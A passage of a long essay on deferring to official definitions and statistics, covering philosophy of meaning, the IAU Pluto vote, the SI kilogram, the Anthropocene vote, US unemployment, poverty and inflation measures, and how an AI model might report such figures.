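David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. Some dependent bodies do add evidence when they agree. If a national agency checks the international agency's data before adopting its conclusion, and sometimes refuses to adopt it, its agreement is a sign that the data passed the check. The second body's agreement adds evidence if it would have been more likely to disagree had the first body been wrong.

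### Deferring about what a word means

People defer about facts because someone else is better placed to know them. That reason doesn't settle whether to use the official meaning of "unemployed", because people defer about meaning in order to use a word in the same sense as others.

In "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975), Hilary Putnam described a division of linguistic labour. People buy and wear gold without being able to tell it from a good imitation, because they can rely on others who know the tests. When they say "gold", they still refer to the same metal as when the experts use the word. Putnam admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech, yet he still meant elms when he said "elm".

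Tyler Burge took this further in "Individualism and the Mental" (1979). His example is a man with arthritis who comes to believe it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible because arthritis affects only joints. The man accepts the correction and asks what else could be wrong with his thigh. Burge then imagines a community in which doctors also use "arthritis" for some conditions outside the joints. If the same man with the same history lived there, his belief about his thigh could be true, because the word would express a different concept. So what people think, not only what they say, depends partly on how others in their community use words.

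Pre-emption is easier to defend here. The patient has no reason to weigh his own definition of arthritis against the doctor's, since he meant whatever doctors mean by the word. But after the correction, he still doesn't know what is wrong with his thigh. Similarly, someone can accept a statistical office's definition of "unemployed" and still doubt its count of unemployed people.

Semantic deference needs a group that other speakers accept as specialists, and for many political words there isn't one. In "Essentially Contested Concepts" (1956), W. B. Gallie discussed words such as "art" and "democracy". People use these words to praise a complex achievement, and they reasonably disagree about which parts of it matter most. Each side knows that others dispute its use and defends it against theirs. A government department that defined "democracy" would be joining that dispute, with no special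 claim to settle it.

Sally Haslanger raised a different difficulty in "Gender and Race: (What) Are They? (What) Do We Want Them To Be?" (2000). She asked what people need a concept for and proposed definitions to suit that purpose. She defined women partly by their subordinate social position because she wanted a concept that would help in fighting injustice, not a description of how most people use the word. On this approach, specialists could agree completely on a definition that suits a particular purpose badly. Knowing how to count doesn't make statisticians experts in what is worth counting, and an unemployment measure that works well for setting interest rates may leave out people whom a researcher studying hardship wants to count.

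Haslanger argued openly for her definitions, and an assistant that departs from an official meaning should be just as open about it.

Burge's patient suggests that we can test whether a speaker is deferring to an institution by asking how they would respond to a correction. Someone who wants to know whether the monthly statistics count them as unemployed will accept the statistical office's rule immediately. Someone who calls a group terrorist, on learning that no government lists it, may reply that the lists are incomplete. That person was never deferring to the lists, so an answer that only cites them would not address the question.

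### Assistants as laypeople and as authorities

An AI assistant is an unusual layperson when it reads an agency's report and an unusual authority when a user believes its answer.

An AI model is in a layperson's position, but it has read far more than the laypeople Hardwig and Goldman had in mind. It can often follow a technical argument that a novice could not, so it is better able to assess the reasons directly, as Lackey recommends. But much of what it has read is the published evidence that the agency also used. If its credence of 0.7 comes from that evidence, the double-counting reply applies, and its final credence should be closer to 0.10 than 0.21.

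The training text may also include the agency's own statements and thousands of articles repeating them. If a model's credence already reflects a denial, the model should not lower it again on finding the same denial through a web search. In the example, that mistake would lower the credence from 0.21 to 0.03, as though a second independent body had also denied the claim. Schuster and colleagues found that models are sensitive to repetition, which suggests that they are prone to this error.

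An assistant may be able to rerun an agency's calculations on published data, but it can't find out during a conversation whether the survey staff interviewed the right households. So for most questions about official figures, it depends on the agency much as everyone else does. It needs a specific reason to depart from the agency's finding, such as evidence the agency did not consider or signs of interference.

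Zagzebski accepts that a satellite-navigation system can be an epistemic authority, since a driver may do better by following it than by working out the route. Users could have the same reason to defer to an assistant on subjects where it is more reliable than they are. Zagzebski also agrees with Benjamin McMyler that authority in its fullest sense involves trust between persons, which a navigation system can't offer. That is a good reason not to treat an assistant like a trusted doctor, but it doesn't show that the assistant's answers are poor evidence.

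The harder problem is how users would know when to defer. Of Goldman's five kinds of evidence, the assistant's arguments are the easiest to get, but they are also where he warns most about being misled by polish. Assistants write fluently whether or not they are right. Someone who asks about a disputed official statistic may never learn that the answer was wrong, whereas a driver soon notices a navigation system's mistake.

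Lackey's work on relayed testimony bears on how an assistant should pass on an official finding. She describes an oncologist, Matilda, who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer. Matilda has not seen the test results and is relying entirely on a competent colleague, who gave her the diagnosis but no details. Lackey accepts that Matilda may know the diagnosis but thinks she should not simply assert it, because a patient expects an expert to be able to answer questions about their judgement.

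An assistant that has read one sentence of an agency's press release is in a similar position. It can report the finding and its source, but it shouldn't endorse the finding as though it had assessed the evidence. Hardwig's account is more permissive, since experts rely on one another's results all the time and he thinks knowledge can pass along such a chain. The two views are compatible if the assistant names the agency, because the user can then go to someone who can answer the questions.

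Attribution also helps users count their sources correctly. If an assistant repeats an agency's finding as its own view, a user who then checks the agency's website will seem to have two sources when there is only one. With millions of users, the finding can be repeated in essays, articles and conversations until it looks like a broad consensus. If somebody dictated the finding, all of those apparent confirmations will be worthless too.

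## What can a scientific union or standards body settle by decision?

People who defer to specialists about a word assume that the specialists agree on its meaning. When specialists disagree, they sometimes vote. Voting can be a sensible way to choose a definition, for a reason the philosopher David Lewis set out in *Convention* (1969), but not to find out how far away Pluto is.

Lewis studied situations in which people care more about doing the same thing as each other than about which thing they do. For example, driving works whether everyone keeps left or everyone keeps right. On his account, people follow a convention because they expect others to, and a different convention would also have worked if everyone had followed it. Conventions can develop without any agreement, but people learn what to expect of each other quickly from a public decision.

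Definitions are rarely as neutral as the side of the road, because specialists usually have a favourite. Suppose an astronomer gains $c$ from using the same definition as a colleague, and $b$ from using the one they personally prefer. If a share $q$ of colleagues use the official definition, joining them is worth $cq$, while holding out is worth $c(1-q) + b$. Joining is better when

$$q > \frac{1}{2} + \frac{b}{2c}$$

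With $c = 10$ and $b = 2$, a dissenter should conform once more than 60 per cent of colleagues have. If $b$ is larger than $c$, the threshold is above 100 per cent, so no majority gives the dissenter a reason to conform. A vote can therefore settle usage among people who mainly need to understand one another, but it has little effect on people who need the word for a different purpose.

### The planet vote

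The International Astronomical Union (IAU) has overseen the naming of planets and moons since 1919. Ekers, its president at the time of the Pluto decision, noted in *IAU Planet Definition Committee* (2006) that no national or international law enforces the union's decisions. The union had managed without a definition of "planet" until astronomers found Eris, a body beyond Pluto that they then thought was larger. It was hard to justify calling Pluto a planet but not Eris.

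A committee of 19 planetary scientists failed to agree on a definition in 2005, according to the AAS Division for Planetary Sciences (2006), part of the American Astronomical Society. A smaller committee then proposed to count anything that orbits a star and has enough gravity to pull itself into a near-sphere, which would have given the Solar System 12 planets. After a week of heated argument in Prague, the members passed something else. Under the resolution that the IAU (2006) published on 24 August, a planet

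- orbits the Sun
- has enough mass for its own gravity to make it nearly round
- has cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit.

Pluto fails only the last condition, because it shares its region with many other icy bodies. The IAU classified it as a "dwarf planet", which, despite the name, is not a kind of planet under the IAU's definitions.

Another IAU release (2006) explained that members would vote by holding up yellow ballots, and that a majority of those present and voting would decide. More than 2,500 astronomers came to the assembly, but only 424 stayed for the vote, according to Space.com's *Pluto Demoted*. Alan Stern, who led NASA's mission to Pluto, complained in the same article that less than 5 per cent of the world's astronomers had voted, and he expected the profession to overturn the result.

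Turnout matters more for a convention than for a fact, because a vote by a few people is weaker evidence that everyone else will go along. It would be irrelevant to a vote about a fact, since even a unanimous profession can be wrong. Most textbooks and museums did go along, and that did more to establish the convention than the vote did. Some of the choices were close to arbitrary. A proposal to call Pluto's class "plutonian objects" failed by 186 votes to 183, so two members switching sides would have changed the result without changing anything about Pluto itself.

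### How clear is "cleared"?

The clearing condition, read literally, would exclude Earth, because many asteroids cross its orbit. Supporters of the condition meant that a planet must dominate its zone, but the IAU gave no figure for how dominant it must be. *The Minimum Mass of Planets, Dwarf Planets, and Planetary-scale Satellites* (2025) points out that the roundness condition has the same defect, since nobody has agreed on how round a body must be.

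The astronomer Jean-Luc Margot proposed a threshold in *A Quantitative Criterion for Defining Planets* (2015). It is the mass a body needs to clear its orbital zone within the main lifetime of its star:

$$m_{\min} \approx 0.0012 \, M^{5/2} \, a^{9/8}$$

Here $m_{\min}$ is the required mass as a multiple of the Earth's, and $M$ is the star's mass as a multiple of the Sun's. The distance from the star, $a$, is in astronomical units (au), and one unit is the average distance from the Earth to the Sun. The required mass rises with distance. For bodies orbiting the Sun, the formula gives:

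| Body | Distance (au) | Mass required (Earths) | Actual mass (Earths) | Actual ÷ required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.39 | 0.0004 | 0.055 | 130 |
| Earth | 1 | 0.0012 | 1 | 830 |
| Mars | 1.52 | 0.0019 | 0.107 | 55 |
| Ceres | 2.77 | 0.0038 | 0.00016 | 0.04 |
| Pluto | 39.5 | 0.075 | 0.0022 | 0.03 |

Mars has the narrowest margin of the eight planets and is still at 55 times its threshold, while Ceres, the largest asteroid, is at about a twenty-fifth of its threshold. That gap is so wide that the vagueness of "cleared" makes no practical difference in the Solar System.

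The opening words of the IAU's 2006 resolution limit its definition of a planet to "our Solar System", so it doesn't deny that planets orbit other stars. But the IAU's press summary gives the three conditions without that limit, and an assistant that retrieved only the summary could conclude that the thousands of known exoplanets are not planets. Margot's definition would cover them. It would also drop the roundness requirement, because anything heavy enough to clear its orbit is probably round, and set an upper limit of 13 Jupiter masses.

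The IAU has not adopted it, and Pluto was still officially a dwarf planet on the vote's twentieth anniversary (Cooper, 2026, *It's been 20 years since Pluto lost planet status*). NASA's head, Jared Isaacman, wants Pluto to be a planet again, according to ntv's *Nasa-Chef entfacht Streit um Planetenstatus von Pluto neu* (2026). NASA can call Pluto whatever it likes in its own publications, but it can't change the IAU's definition, and the campaigns to restore Pluto's status are not working, according to IFLScience's *20 Years Ago, Pluto Stopped Being A Planet* (2026). New discoveries may put more pressure on the definition than Pluto's admirers do. National Geographic's *Pluto Got Demoted 20 Years Ago* (2026) describes a gaseous world almost the size of Jupiter that orbits a brown dwarf, an object too heavy to be a planet and too light to be a star. The brown dwarf itself orbits a star, and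 astronomers don't know whether to call the gaseous world a planet, a moon or something else.

### Orbits or geology?

Many planetary scientists think the IAU picked the wrong property to define planets. *Moons Are Planets* (2021) argues that the most useful classification is by geological complexity, regardless of what a body orbits. Pluto and the large moons would then be planets. Someone who studies ice, mountains or atmospheres learns more by comparing Pluto with Neptune's moon Triton than by comparing Mercury with Jupiter, both of which the IAU classes as planets.

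The table above supports another argument for this side, which is that a category is of little use to a geologist if a body can enter or leave it by moving. Pluto would have nearly twice the mass it needs to count as a planet if it orbited at the Earth's distance from the Sun, and Mercury would have too little if it orbited at Pluto's distance.

*Moons Are Planets* also argues that scientists of the Copernican Revolution counted moons as planets, and that astronomers taught this classification until the 1920s. It traces the idea that moons are not planets to the wider public, which had kept parts of the older Earth-centred picture. If this is right, the IAU can't claim to have made the traditional scientific concept more precise. But how Galileo's contemporaries used the word is weak evidence about which use would help scientists most today.

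Defenders of the orbital definition reply that it also picks out something real. *What is a planet?* argues that there is a natural dividing line, a wide gap between bodies that dominate their orbital zones and bodies that share them with many others. The gap reflects how the bodies formed, because a planet swept up or scattered most of the material near its orbit and an asteroid did not. The geological definition has no such gap, since roundness comes in degrees. But the orbital definition has trouble with some cases, such as a planet thrown out of its system, which *Planetesimals To Brown Dwarfs* raises as a difficulty for any definition of this type.

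Both sides of the debate over what counts as a planet accept the same masses, orbits and photographs. They disagree about which generalisations the word "planet" should help people make, and each classification supports some generalisations that the other obscures. The members in Prague could choose which classification the union would use, but their vote isn't evidence that it explains more than the other.

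### How a measured number became exact

Almost everyone who uses kilograms wants the same thing from them, so a decision about the kilogram meets much less resistance. Until 2019 the kilogram was defined as the mass of a platinum-iridium cylinder in a vault near Paris, so the cylinder was exactly one kilogram even if it gained or lost material. Over about a century, the masses of the cylinder and its official copies drifted apart by roughly 50 micrograms, and nobody could tell which had changed.

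In 2018 the General Conference on Weights and Measures (CGPM), at which governments decide on units, based all seven base units on fixed values of constants, as its later resolution *On the report prepared by the International Committee for Weights and Measures* recalls. The kilogram now depends on the Planck constant, $h$, which relates the energy of light to its frequency. The conference set $h$ at exactly $6.62607015 \times 10^{-34}$ joule seconds. A joule second is a kilogram times a square metre per second, and the metre and the second have definitions of their own, so fixing $h$ also fixes the kilogram:

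$$1\ \text{kg} = \frac{h}{6.62607015 \times 10^{-34}}\ \text{m}^{-2}\,\text{s}$$

The digits of $h$ stop there because its value was chosen, not discovered. That decision moved the uncertainty from the constant to the cylinder without altering either of them. Before the change, the cylinder's mass was exact and $h$ had a measured value with some uncertainty. Now $h$ is exact, and the cylinder has a measured mass, which at the changeover was one kilogram, give or take about 10 micrograms.

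The delegates still needed the right digits, and only experiments could supply those. The CGPM had been encouraging national laboratories to work towards a new kilogram since 1999, as it recalled in 2014 in *On the future revision of the International System of Units, the SI*. One method uses a Kibble balance, which holds up a weight with the magnetic force on a coil carrying a current $I$. The operators then move the coil through the same magnetic field at a speed $v$ and measure the voltage $U$ that this produces. Combining the two steps gives

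$$mgv = UI$$

where $m$ is the mass and $g$ the local acceleration due to gravity. Quantum effects allow physicists to express the electrical side in terms of $h$, so a known mass gives a value for $h$. Since 2019 laboratories have run the same experiment in reverse, using the fixed $h$ to find an unknown mass. A separate method counts the atoms in a nearly perfect silicon sphere. The committee responsible for mass standards wanted at least three independent results that agreed, each with an uncertainty of no more than 50 parts in a billion and at least one of no more than 20.

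If the delegates had ignored all this and fixed a value that was off by one part in a million, the new definition would not have been false, but every existing one-kilogram weight would have been wrong by a milligram, and laboratories would have had good reason to ignore the decision.

The second may be the next unit to be redefined. Since 1967 it has been 9,192,631,770 periods of a particular radiation from caesium atoms, but optical clocks are now up to 100 times as precise as caesium ones, according to Ruher's *La seconde va être redéfinie d'ici 2030* (2026). *On a definition of the SI second* (2019) described a redefinition as possible as early as 2026. In *Session II of the 114th meeting* (2025), the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) recorded that specialists had not agreed whether to use one atomic frequency or a combination of several, and that it expected the final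 decision in 2030. When the definition changes, caesium's number will stay the same at first but will no longer be exact, as *Properties of a definition of the SI second* (2025) explains, so clockmakers will have to measure it.

The CGPM did settle another question about time on 15 October 2026. Since 1972, timekeepers have added 27 leap seconds to keep official world time within 0.9 seconds of the Earth's rotation. Luo (2026), in *国际计量大会决定取消闰秒*, reports that the permitted difference will be an hour from 20 May 2027, so official time can run for centuries without an adjustment. The decision does not make the Earth's rotation any less irregular. The CGPM also remains the body that defines world time only while other people find it worth following. According to the BIPM's record, officials worried that industry, which wanted an early date, might turn to a different time scale if the conference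 delayed.

### The Anthropocene vote

Geologists divide Earth's history into named units, and the current epoch is the Holocene. In 2001 the chemist Paul Crutzen proposed that human activity had ended it and begun a new interval, the Anthropocene. A working group spent almost 15 years on the idea and in October 2023 proposed a formal epoch that would start around 1950, with its reference point in the sediment of Crawford Lake in Ontario.

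The subcommission responsible for recent geological time rejected the proposal for an Anthropocene epoch in March 2024, by 12 votes to 4 with 3 abstentions. *The Anthropocene* (2024), the International Union of Geological Sciences' account, lists the main objections. Farming and industry had changed the planet long before 1950. An epoch shorter than a human lifetime would fit poorly among units that last thousands or millions of years. And human effects began at different times in different places, whereas a formal unit needs a single starting point. Some geologists preferred to call the Anthropocene an event, a label that needs no formal approval and is also used for the rise of oxygen in the atmosphere. A geologist could accept all these objections and still agree that people have transformed the planet.

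The subcommission's chair and a vice-chair disputed the result, calling it an "alleged" vote in a press statement that Clifford (2024) reproduces. Before the vote, they had objected that the discussion was too short and left out relevant information, and afterwards they alleged a breach of the statutes. The IUGS replies that the organisers had already extended the discussion by a month and had followed the rules. The parent commission's executive accepted the vote, and 15 of the 17 subcommission chairs supported it.

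The IUGS was defending its own process, so its account shouldn't be the only evidence that the process was fair. But the complaint matters less to the outcome because the margin was wide. Even if the three members who did not vote had all supported the proposal, it would have lost by 12 to 7, so a longer discussion would have had to change several members' minds to reverse the result.

The University of Vienna's *Statement on the IUGS Anthropocene Decision* expresses concern that the leading geological bodies were negating evidence of human impact. The statement seems to mistake a decision about a time scale for a finding of fact. The IUGS calls the Anthropocene an "invaluable descriptor" and expects scientists, politicians and the public to go on using the word. The vote doesn't show that historians who write about the Anthropocene are wrong, because they don't need a boundary that geologists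 can locate in sediment.

### What an answer can take from a vote

An assistant can use the kilogram without naming the CGPM, which would add nothing for someone weighing flour. For "Is Pluto a planet?", a good short answer is that it isn't under the IAU's definition, though many planetary scientists use a broader one. It would be false to say that scientists discovered in 2006 that Pluto is not a planet.

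The question "Are we living in the Anthropocene?" needs a more careful answer, because a student of stratigraphy and a reader of environmental history may mean different things by it. The student needs to know that the formal epoch is still the Holocene. The reader of environmental history probably wants to know how much people have changed the planet, and answering only "no" would suggest that geologists had studied this and found little change.

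## Which figure is right when official and rival economic measures disagree?

People who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet still agree on its mass. Economic statistics are harder to separate into definition and measurement, because the public sees only one number that combines them. In the summer of 2026, someone could read that US unemployment was about 4 per cent or about 25 per cent, and both figures came from the same government survey. Such figures usually differ because they measure different things, but sometimes one of them is wrong.

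### Who counts as unemployed

US unemployment fell to 4.0 per cent in November 2026 (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). The figure comes from a monthly survey of about 60,000 households for the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). The BLS's *How the Government Measures Unemployment* explains that interviewers ask what each person did in a particular week, never whether they are unemployed, and a computer classifies the answers. People count as unemployed if they had no job that week, had actively looked for one in the previous four weeks and were available to start. Workers waiting to return from a temporary layoff also count, even if they haven't looked for other work.

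In the official unemployment rate, anyone who did any paid work during the survey week counts as employed, even a shop assistant who wanted 40 hours and got three. Sending an application counts as looking for work, but reading job advertisements doesn't. The rate doesn't depend on who claims unemployment benefit, although many people think it does.

The US rule follows an international standard set by labour statisticians at conferences of the International Labour Organization, a UN agency. The standard has the same three conditions, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, uses it to compare its members. Unemployment in July 2026 was 4.9 per cent across the OECD and 6.1 per cent in the European Union, according to the OECD (2026). These comparisons are slightly rough because Canada, for example, counts looking at job advertisements as searching for work.

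The BLS publishes the official rate, U-3, alongside five alternatives. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Table A-15. Alternative measures of labor underutilization* (2026) gives these figures for May 2026:

| Measure | Who it includes | Rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| U-1 | People unemployed for 15 weeks or longer | 1.8 |
| U-2 | People who lost a job or finished a temporary one | 2.0 |
| U-3 | All unemployed people (the official rate) | 4.3 |
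| U-4 | U-3 plus discouraged workers | 4.6 |
| U-5 | U-4 plus everyone else marginally attached to the labour force | 5.3 |
| U-6 | U-5 plus part-time workers who want full-time work | 8.1 |

People are marginally attached if they want a job, could take one and have looked in the past year, but not in the past four weeks. Discouraged workers are the marginally attached people who stopped looking because of the job market, for example because they believed there was no work for them.

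Imagine a town of 1,000 adults. Of these, 600 have jobs, including 40 who work part-time because they can't find full-time work. Another 30 are looking for work, 20 are marginally attached, and the other 350 are retired, studying or otherwise outside the labour force. Then

$$\text{U-3} = \frac{30}{600 + 30} \approx 4.8\%$$

$$\text{U-6} = \frac{30 + 20 + 40}{600 + 30 + 20} = \frac{90}{650} \approx 13.8\%$$

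If 10 of the 30 people looking for work give up, U-3 falls to 20/620, or 3.2 per cent, although nobody has found a job. U-6 stays at 13.8 per cent because it still counts those 10 people, now as marginally attached. If employers instead give full-time hours to 10 of the part-time workers, U-6 falls to 12.3 per cent and U-3 doesn't change. This kind of improvement happened in November 2026, when the number of part-time workers who wanted full-time work fell by 8 per cent in a month, according to Marketplace's *The number of part-time workers who want full-time jobs fell in November* (2026).

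The first kind of change may have happened too. Rainey attributes November's fall in unemployment to people leaving the labour force, which he says has shrunk by a million in a year. But Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, shows that the yearly figure is misleading. The BLS adopts new population estimates every January without revising the earlier months, so the 2025 and 2026 totals are not comparable. In an experimental BLS series that corrects for this, the labour force grew by 337,000. An assistant that subtracted one official total from the other would therefore mislead the user, even if its arithmetic were correct.

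### The Ludwig Institute's "true rate"

The figure of about 25 per cent comes from the Ludwig Institute for Shared Economic Prosperity (LISEP), founded by the former bank regulator Eugene Ludwig. Allwork.Space (2026) reports that LISEP's rate was 24.9 per cent in July 2026, when the official rate was 4.1 per cent. LISEP's *True Rate of Unemployment* defines its rate as the share of the labour force that has no job, wants full-time work but doesn't have it, or earns less than about $25,000 a year before tax.

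Suppose that 80 other workers in the town earn less than that. The "true rate" is then (30 + 40 + 80)/630, or 23.8 per cent, and 120 of the 150 people it includes have jobs. The proportion is similar nationally. Both rates are shares of the labour force, so if 4.1 per cent have no job, about five in six of the people in LISEP's 24.9 per cent are working.

Ludwig accepts the government's data. In an article that Portside republished, he calls the BLS survey the "gold standard" and says the problem is what policymakers infer from the headline rate. He has a point, because unemployment can be low while millions of people can't live on their wages. But calling his measure the "true" rate suggests that the official one is false.

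*The Return of Data* (2025), a post on the blog Economist Writing Every Day, objects that the measure combines underemployment with something like poverty, and uses each person's own wage instead of household income. Both a student with a Saturday job and a well-paid lawyer's spouse who chooses to work two days a week would count as "functionally unemployed". In *Blame the Right-Wing Noise Machine, Not the Facts on the Ground* (2025), the economist Brad DeLong responds to Ludwig's claim that the measure explains why voters were unhappy in 2024. He points out that the functionally unemployed share was always this high or higher, so it can't show that 2024 was unusually bad. He would still welcome an official "U-7" based on asking workers whether they earn enough to make ends meet.

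The measure also changes little when the job market does. LISEP's *Ludwig Institute Launches New Economic Indicator* (2020) gave a rate of 26.1 per cent for September 2020, when the pandemic had pushed official unemployment to 7.9 per cent. By July 2026 the official rate had almost halved, while LISEP's had fallen by only 1.2 percentage points. LISEP's rate is therefore a poor guide to whether the economy is in a slump, which the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, needs to know when it sets interest rates. The measure is more useful as a rough indication of how many people have inadequate work.

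Some economists accept the official definition of unemployment but dispute the count. Econbrowser's *Measuring unemployment and labor-force participation* describes research by Hie Joo Ahn and James Hamilton on survey numbers that cannot all be correct. Their paper estimates that the official rate is about two percentage points too low on average. Better data could show whether that estimate is right, but not whether low-paid workers should count as unemployed, because that depends on the definition.

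### Two poverty lines, two stories about children

The official US poverty line began as a shortcut that Mollie Orshansky, an economist at the Social Security Administration, devised in the early 1960s to study child poverty. The government had worked out the cost of a minimal diet, but there was no accepted minimum for housing, clothing and everything else. A 1955 survey had found that families of three or more spent about a third of their after-tax income on food, so she multiplied the cost of the cheapest official food plan by three. The federal anti-poverty office adopted her line in 1965, and the Bureau of the Budget made a version of it the official statistical measure in 1969.

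Since then, the government has raised the line with prices but has not reconsidered the multiplier. American households now spend about an eighth of their budgets on food, so Orshansky's method would now give a multiplier of about eight. Her line was a reasonable convention for its time, but it has lasted because it is official, long after the reason for multiplying by three disappeared.

The official measure compares this line with a family's cash income before tax. It therefore leaves out food stamps, housing subsidies and tax credits, which are some of the government's main ways of reducing poverty. The Supplemental Poverty Measure (SPM), which the Census Bureau has published since 2011, uses a broader calculation:

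$$\begin{aligned}\text{resources} ={}& \text{cash income} + \text{non-cash benefits} + \text{tax credits} \\ &- \text{taxes} - \text{work and childcare costs} \\ &- \text{medical costs} - \text{child support paid}\end{aligned}$$

The poverty line in the US Supplemental Poverty Measure depends on what households have recently spent on food, clothing, housing, utilities, telephone and internet, and it is higher where housing costs more.

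The two measures gave very different pictures of child poverty in 2021 and 2022:

| Year | Official child poverty (%) | Supplemental child poverty (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 15.3 | 5.2 |
| 2022 | 15.0 | 12.4 |
| 2024 | 14.3 | 13.4 |

For 2021, Congress raised the child tax credit to as much as $3,600 per child and extended the full amount to families with little or no income. It also sent most households stimulus payments. When these measures ended, child poverty more than doubled under the Supplemental Poverty Measure. The official rate hardly changed, because it counts only pre-tax cash income, which excludes both kinds of payment. Someone who used the official rate to judge the credit would conclude that the credit did nothing to reduce child poverty, but that rate could not have shown an effect of any size.

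The supplemental measure sometimes shows more poverty than the official one. In 2024, the official rate for the whole population was 10.6 per cent and the supplemental rate was 12.9 per cent. Medical costs are one reason the supplemental rate was higher, and they raise it particularly among people over 65.

European statistics usually define poverty relative to what other people have. The European Union's statistical office counts people as at risk of poverty if their disposable income, adjusted for household size, is below 60 per cent of their country's median. By that standard, 16.2 per cent of people in the EU were at risk in 2024. If everybody's income doubled while prices stayed the same, this rate would not change, but official US poverty would fall sharply. (The World Bank's international line, which it raised in 2025, is fixed in the same way as the US one, though far lower.)

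Comparing 10.6 per cent with 16.2 per cent therefore doesn't show that Americans are less likely to be poor. The OECD sets the poverty line at half the national median income for all its members, and by that measure about 18 per cent of Americans are poor. An assistant comparing countries should use one definition for all of them, even if that means setting aside each country's official rate.

### Why there are several inflation rates

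The consumer price index (CPI), another BLS product, measures the change in the cost of a basket of things that urban households buy. One difficulty is that people buy less of whatever becomes more expensive. Suppose a household spends equal amounts on beef and chicken, and beef goes up by 20 per cent. The old basket now costs 10 per cent more. But the household switches partly to chicken, so that beef makes up only 44 per cent of its spending. A second index, the chained CPI, uses the average of the old and new shares:

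$$1.20^{(0.50 + 0.44)/2} \approx 1.09$$

Inflation is then 9 per cent instead of 10. The chained index better reflects how people adapt, but its final figures come out about a year late because the BLS has to find out what people bought. Federal tax brackets have followed the chained index since 2018, while Social Security payments follow a version of the ordinary CPI.

The Federal Reserve defines its 2 per cent inflation target by a third index, the BEA's price index for personal consumption expenditures (PCE). The PCE index includes spending on people's behalf, such as medical care that employers and the government pay for, so health care has more weight in it than in the CPI and housing has less. PCE inflation is usually a few tenths of a point below CPI inflation. An assistant should use the PCE index for a question about the Fed's target and the CPI for a pensioner's question about how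 much Social Security will go up.

Housing causes the most confusion. A house is both a place to live and an investment, and the CPI is supposed to cover only the first. Since 1983 the BLS has estimated what owners would pay to rent their own homes, based on the rents of similar homes. This *owners' equivalent rent* makes up about a quarter of the index, although nobody pays it. An owner with a fixed-rate mortgage may have the same housing costs every year while the index rises. A first-time buyer may face a much larger increase than the index shows, so the CPI is a poor way to explain why someone can't afford a house.

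Statisticians also adjust prices for quality. If a shop replaces a $1,000 laptop with a $1,050 model whose extra memory is worth $80, they treat the new price as $970 and record a 3 per cent fall. That may annoy a buyer who didn't want more memory and has to pay $50 more. But ignoring the improvement would also be an estimate, because it would value the extra memory at zero.

### When the rival figure is badly built

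John Williams, who runs the website ShadowStats, claims that changes like these have hidden most of the inflation in the United States. His best-known series is supposed to show what inflation would be under the government's methods of 1980, and for years it was about seven percentage points above the official rate. It's reasonable to ask what the old methods would show, but Williams takes the official rate and adds an amount for the changes, rather than collecting prices and applying the old methods to them.

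The economist Ed Dolan argued in 2015 that much of this amount came from mistakenly adding up annual effects. Suppose a new method lowers measured inflation by 0.3 points a year. After 17 years, the index is about 5 per cent lower than it would have been, but inflation in the seventeenth year is still only 0.3 points lower. Adding the 17 effects together and applying the 5.1-point total to a single year's inflation confuses the price level with the rate at which prices rise. BLS research that applies newer methods to older data suggests that the changes lowered measured inflation by about half a point a year.

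The ShadowStats figures also have consequences that anyone can check. Suppose official inflation averages 2.5 per cent for 20 years and total spending in the economy grows by 4.5 per cent a year, which is roughly what happened in the United States early this century. If inflation were really seven points higher, output at the end of that time, as a share of what it was at the start, would be

$$\left(\frac{1.045}{1.095}\right)^{20} \approx 0.39$$

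The economy would have shrunk by about 60 per cent. A collapse that large would be obvious from employment, electricity use and the number of cars on the road, and no such collapse happened.

LISEP's rate has a misleading name, but it measures roughly what its definition describes, and other researchers can calculate it from the same survey. The ShadowStats figure doesn't accurately measure what it is meant to measure. An assistant can offer LISEP's rate to someone interested in low pay, but it should tell a user who cites ShadowStats that the figure is wrong and explain why.

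Official figures can have defects too. The US government shut down from 1 October to 12 November 2025, and nobody carried out the October household survey, so October has no official unemployment rate. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) published a two-month change from September to November instead. There is no overall CPI for October either. The BLS checks the rent of each home in its sample only every six months, and for the homes it missed in October it carried the old rents forward, in effect assuming they had not gone up. This held down measured inflation until the BLS returned to those homes in April 2026.

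No official rate exists for October 2025, and a language model should say so. It could easily produce a plausible rate by averaging the months on either side, but it should label any number it offers as an estimate.

### "Is unemployment really 4%?"

In December 2026, an assistant could answer:

> Yes, by the standard definition, 4.0 per cent of Americans who were working or looking for work were unemployed in November, meaning they had no job, had looked for one in the past four weeks and could have started work. That leaves out people who have stopped looking, and it counts part-time workers as employed even if they want full-time jobs. A broader official measure, U-6, includes many of these people and was 8.1 per cent in May. The figure of about 25 per cent that you may have seen also includes people who have jobs but earn very little.

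This approach uses the official definition and explains what the other figures add. If the user mentions that their hours have been cut, U-6 should come first, because the official rate counts them as fully employed. If the user suspects that the rate is low only because people have stopped looking for work, the share of 25- to 54-year-olds with jobs is more useful, since it doesn't depend on who is looking. Berger puts that share at 80.7 per cent in November, unchanged from October.

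A user who says "really" may also suspect that somebody has tampered with the figure, perhaps because President Trump dismissed the head of the BLS in 2025. That user needs information about how the survey works, who could interfere with it and whether there is any sign that they have, rather than more definitions.

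## How should diagnoses decided by committee be treated?

Committees write the definitions of mental disorders, and sometimes people vote on them. A change in one of these definitions can decide whether an insurer pays for someone's treatment, whereas nobody would gain or lose a job if the Bureau of Labor Statistics changed its definition of unemployment. The committees are the authority on the official criteria, but they are a less certain guide to whether a category corresponds to a real illness.

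### Who writes the manuals

The American Psychiatric Association (APA), a professional society, publishes the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, or DSM. Its board of trustees appoints a task force for each major edition, and panels of specialists work on groups of related disorders. A typical entry lists symptoms and gives how many a patient must have and for how long. The current edition, DSM-5-TR, was published in 2022 and revises the fifth edition, published in 2013.

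The *International Classification of Diseases* (ICD) covers all of medicine. The WHO prepares each revision, and the governments of its member states adopt it at the World Health Assembly. They adopted ICD-11 in 2019, and it took effect in January 2022. By May 2024, only 14 countries and areas had begun to collect or report data with it, according to the WHO's *International Statistical Classification of Diseases and Related Health Problems (ICD)*. Many others still use ICD-10, which dates from 1990.

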